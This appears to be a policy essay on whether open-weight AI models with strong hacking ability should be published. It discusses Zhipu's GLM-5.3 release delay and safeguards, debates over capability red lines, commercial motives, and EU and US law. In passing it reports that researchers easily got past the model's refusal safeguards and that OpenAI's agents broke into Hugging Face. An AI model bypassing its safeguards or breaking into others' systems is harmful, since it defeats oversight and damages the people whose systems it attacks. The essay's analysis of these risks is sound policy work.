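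Zhipu said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after assessing the model's security and strengthening its safeguards. It first gave access to a small group of partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay an open release before. Wagner took it as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights. Concordia had written a risk framework with Zhipu, so it had an interest in judging the company's caution favorably.

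For safety, Zhipu built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's actions, trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, and reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It also promised to audit selected open-source projects in a programme called Open Source Shield.

Most of these protections work only on Zhipu's own service. The refusal training is part of the downloaded weights, but Anthropic's researchers usually got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques. User verification could not keep people who had downloaded the model from using the sensitive functions, unless Zhipu had removed the underlying skills from the weights. The Epoch AI team's attacks on Firefox show that a good deal of skill remained.

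The delay was short. A maintainer who started work on the day of the announcement and moved at the usual pace for serious flaws might have had a patch ready when the weights came out, but few users would have installed it by then. Zhipu also gave an approximate release date before it had finished the assessments, although a pause works as a limit only if a bad result can extend it.

The pause was still better than none. It gave the partners a chance to look for problems and gave other companies two weeks' notice, and Zhipu set an example that the next developer may find awkward to ignore.

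On 17 August, three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to it in a post and warned that open models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. It had also signed the open letter defending open weights three weeks earlier. OpenAI could consistently sign the letter and fear GLM-5.3 if it draws the line at a certain level of hacking skill, and it had tested gpt-oss for that skill before publishing it.

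Zhipu went ahead with the release, and the weights had been public for more than a month by early October. In late September Anthropic published its report on the model, GLM-5.3. According to Newsroom America, Anthropic argued that the model posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. By that assessment, GLM-5.3 did not meet the condition Amodei had stated in July, when he supported open models that lack dangerous capabilities.

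*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failures in the British and American tests. But K3 scored far lower than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, so its failures are weak evidence of what the newer model could do. Epoch AI's browser experiment is more relevant because it used GLM-5.3. The model succeeded against Firefox but failed against Chrome, which gives each side some support.

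### Lambert's possible red line

In April, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Nathan Lambert wrote on Interconnects that misuse for hacking might be "a red line" that made publishing text models above a certain capability "morally grey". Lambert thought it was too early to treat this as a general reason to stop developing open models. If open models were keeping up in hacking and Mythos was doing little to help defenders, Lambert wanted people to work out how to monitor that specific skill, and perhaps regulate it.

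Lambert also pointed out that many people had expected disinformation to make open models unacceptable somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and it didn't. Lambert thinks image models are already well past the first red line, because people can easily use open ones to make sexual images of others without their consent. Developers kept publishing image models anyway. This precedent is discouraging for anyone who hopes developers will stop once a harm is obvious, though the danger from hacking may frighten governments more.

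In an essay published on Interconnects on 6 October, *The Cyber Risk Discourse is Broken*, Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". That goes a bit far, given the model's lower score for exploiting flaws. The essay's subtitle calls for "acknowledging trade-offs". Lambert argued that critics of open models had in effect made a testable prediction that current open models would cripple the world's computer systems. Lambert thought the evidence so far was against them.

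In April the possible limit had been a level of capability. Once an open model reached that level, Lambert judged it by the harm people could see. The change is reasonable because a hacking test score matters only as a guide to harm, and a month of experience with the real model is better evidence than a guess made beforehand. But no developer could have had that evidence before publishing. If people revise a capability limit whenever a model crosses it and the first month goes well, it is in practice a limit on observed harm.

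Lambert's essay of 30 October, written after the run of serious flaws, suggests how much harm might be too much. Lambert distinguishes between technology companies having to work extra hard to keep people secure and public infrastructure actually going down. The trouble had so far mostly affected companies that run large digital products, and Lambert read reports of overworked incident responders as a sign that the system was working. A power cut caused by an open model would fall into the second category, and by then the model would be on thousands of computers.

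### From no limit to a limit already reached

Some supporters see no need for a limit. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, ends by welcoming the competition between laboratories and asking them to "keep the new models coming". *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter to readers from the same company, had used that break-in to argue for open models. Neither piece gives a reason to expect future models to do more good than harm.

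Saxe has a more careful reason for doubting that a test score should decide the matter: the importance of a new hacking ability depends on who adopts it, how, and how fast. On this view, a model with a given score could be harmless in a country where most organisations patch their software quickly and dangerous in one where they don't. This is a good reason for a limit to take account of the state of defences, but there could still be a limit, since on Saxe's own reasoning a model that attackers adopt faster than defenders would make people less safe.

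Others accept a limit by implication. Reflection AI, which signed the July letter, sent a representative to a June meeting about the American government's testing programme. According to press coverage cited in *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026), the representative argued that open models should get exemptions based on their capabilities. Such exemptions would have to end at some level of capability. Reflection had not yet launched a public model, so a generous exemption for weaker models would have suited it.

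Nearly all earlier open models would have met the condition in Amodei's July reply. But Astral Codex Ten pointed out in August that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that the reply left readers to infer that such models would fail the condition. Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 came out less than two months later. So a company can use the same condition to support most existing open models and oppose the strongest new ones.

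Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns supporters that a single serious misuse could turn the public against openness, and calls for standards with clear thresholds, along with stronger safeguards and a more resilient society. This risk gives supporters a practical reason to accept a limit early, because if they refuse to discuss one until after a disaster, somebody else will probably set it hastily for them.

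### Principle and commerce

A company may stop publishing its best model because it has found a danger or because it can make more money by selling access. These reasons are easy to confuse, since the company has an incentive to describe a commercial decision as a responsible one. A company that withholds a model on principle should explain the danger and what would make publication acceptable, and should keep withholding the model until then even if publishing it would be profitable.

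Meta's record fits both explanations, principle and commercial interest. According to Nolan, Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing Meta's Llama models "doesn't undercut our revenue" because Meta, unlike its rivals, didn't rely on selling access to AI. By October 2026 Meta was selling access to Muse Wonder through its own interface for developers, so publishing that model's weights would have undercut its revenue. Customers of an open model don't pay Meta by default, though Muse Spark Open's licence includes some commercial terms. Wang mentioned security, which is a principled reason, and performance, which is not obviously one.

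Meta's reversal on Muse Spark is also ambiguous. Meta declined to publish the weights in the spring on safety grounds, then published a version of the model in October. In between, Moonshot published K3 and Zhipu published GLM-5.3. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that more than 20 Chinese open models were better than the best Western ones before Meta's release. Muse Spark Open became the strongest American open model by some margin but was still behind the Chinese leaders. By October, Meta could reasonably have concluded that publishing the model would add little risk. It could also have concluded that it was losing influence over developers to Chinese companies, and either conclusion would have been a reason to publish.

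Commercial interests can also push a company towards openness. In July, Lambert urged Microsoft and Meta to publish strong open models because cheap AI would raise demand for the other things they sell. Because of these interests, such a company may be slower to notice a danger than a company that sells access to its models.

The commercial licence terms that Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta attach to some large models protect revenue rather than the public. Zhipu's two-week delay in releasing its model looks more like a concession of principle, since the company was keen to promote the model and gave a safety reason that outsiders could examine. But Zhipu gave up little, because it was already selling the model through its own service during the delay, and the restricted launch invited flattering comparisons with Mythos.

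The clearest case of a developer withholding a model for safety would meet three conditions: releasing the weights would have helped its business, no rival had released a similar open model, and tests had found a serious danger. If the developer kept the model closed and published the test results, business interests could not explain the decision. None of Meta's or Zhipu's decisions in 2026 quite fits that description.

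### Legal lines

Governments can set limits that don't depend on a company's motives. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to document how they made them, and Article 53 exempts open-source developers from some of this documentation. The exemption ends if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Kitson explains that all the requirements then apply, whatever the licence. Constantin says this cutoff falls exactly where frontier models begin.

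By default, a model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can add models below that line. The developer has to test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties don't forbid publishing the weights. Open models that pose systemic risk lose the special treatment the law gives other open models, and their developers have the same duties as developers of closed ones.

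Muse Spark Open shows how hard it can be to tell which side of the line a model is on. It uses 42 billion of its weights at a time, and training takes roughly six calculations for each of those weights and each token of text. It would therefore pass 10^25 after about 40 trillion tokens:

6 × 42 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 10^25

That is a plausible amount of text for a large model in 2026, so a modest change in training could move the model across the line. Kitson connects Meta's decision to publish the model with the exemption in Article 53. That connection seems doubtful even if the model stayed below the line, because the exemption is for models under a free and open-source licence and Meta attached commercial terms to this one. Muse Glimmer, which Meta published under a standard open-source licence, is a better candidate for the exemption.

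Models below the line can also become more capable as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that took 10^25 calculations to train would take about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later. A developer could then publish an equally dangerous model that fell well below the line, unless the Commission noticed and designated it. Testing what a model can do would avoid this problem, but regulators would have to run the tests themselves or trust someone else's.

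Kitson adds that the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and require assessments before a release. It can also order a company to withdraw a model, but this is useful mainly for closed models, because an order has almost no effect on weights that people have already downloaded. For open models, the Commission therefore has to rely mostly on assessments before release. Meta has to follow the rules, but it has refused to sign the voluntary code that helps companies show they are doing so.

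American law has been less settled. According to Lambert, officials were discussing an executive order on open models in July, which would probably apply only to the government's use of Chinese models. Lambert feared a wider rule that would ban or indefinitely delay any open model clearly stronger than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. Over the next four months, Chinese companies published K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro, all stronger than GLM-5.2. The voluntary scheme the White House completed in August covered only closed models.

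*AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wanted rules for both open and closed models, criticised a bill that would have put strong and expensive requirements on closed laboratories while letting anyone post any open model on Hugging Face. Mowshowitz argued that no bill with such an exemption can deal with catastrophic risks. This seems right, at least for hacking, since a company whose model was too dangerous to meet the rules for closed models could escape them by releasing it openly.

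Anthropic's July proposal would avoid this by testing capable models before release, whether or not their weights are open. Both kinds of model would face the same question about dangerous capabilities, but the results could differ. A tester might reasonably approve Anthropic's Fable 5 as a closed service but refuse to let anyone publish its weights, because its safeguards would no longer hold once the weights were public. Open developers may see that as unfair, but a test that ignored how a model is released would be too strict for closed models or too lax for open ones.

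Any such test has to come before publication, because export controls can work only at certain chokepoints afterwards (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The test would also have to cover developers abroad. Lambert argues that if America banned a model that China still allowed, attackers could easily get it, while law-abiding Americans could no longer use it. Lambert thinks only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and in July saw no sign that one was close.
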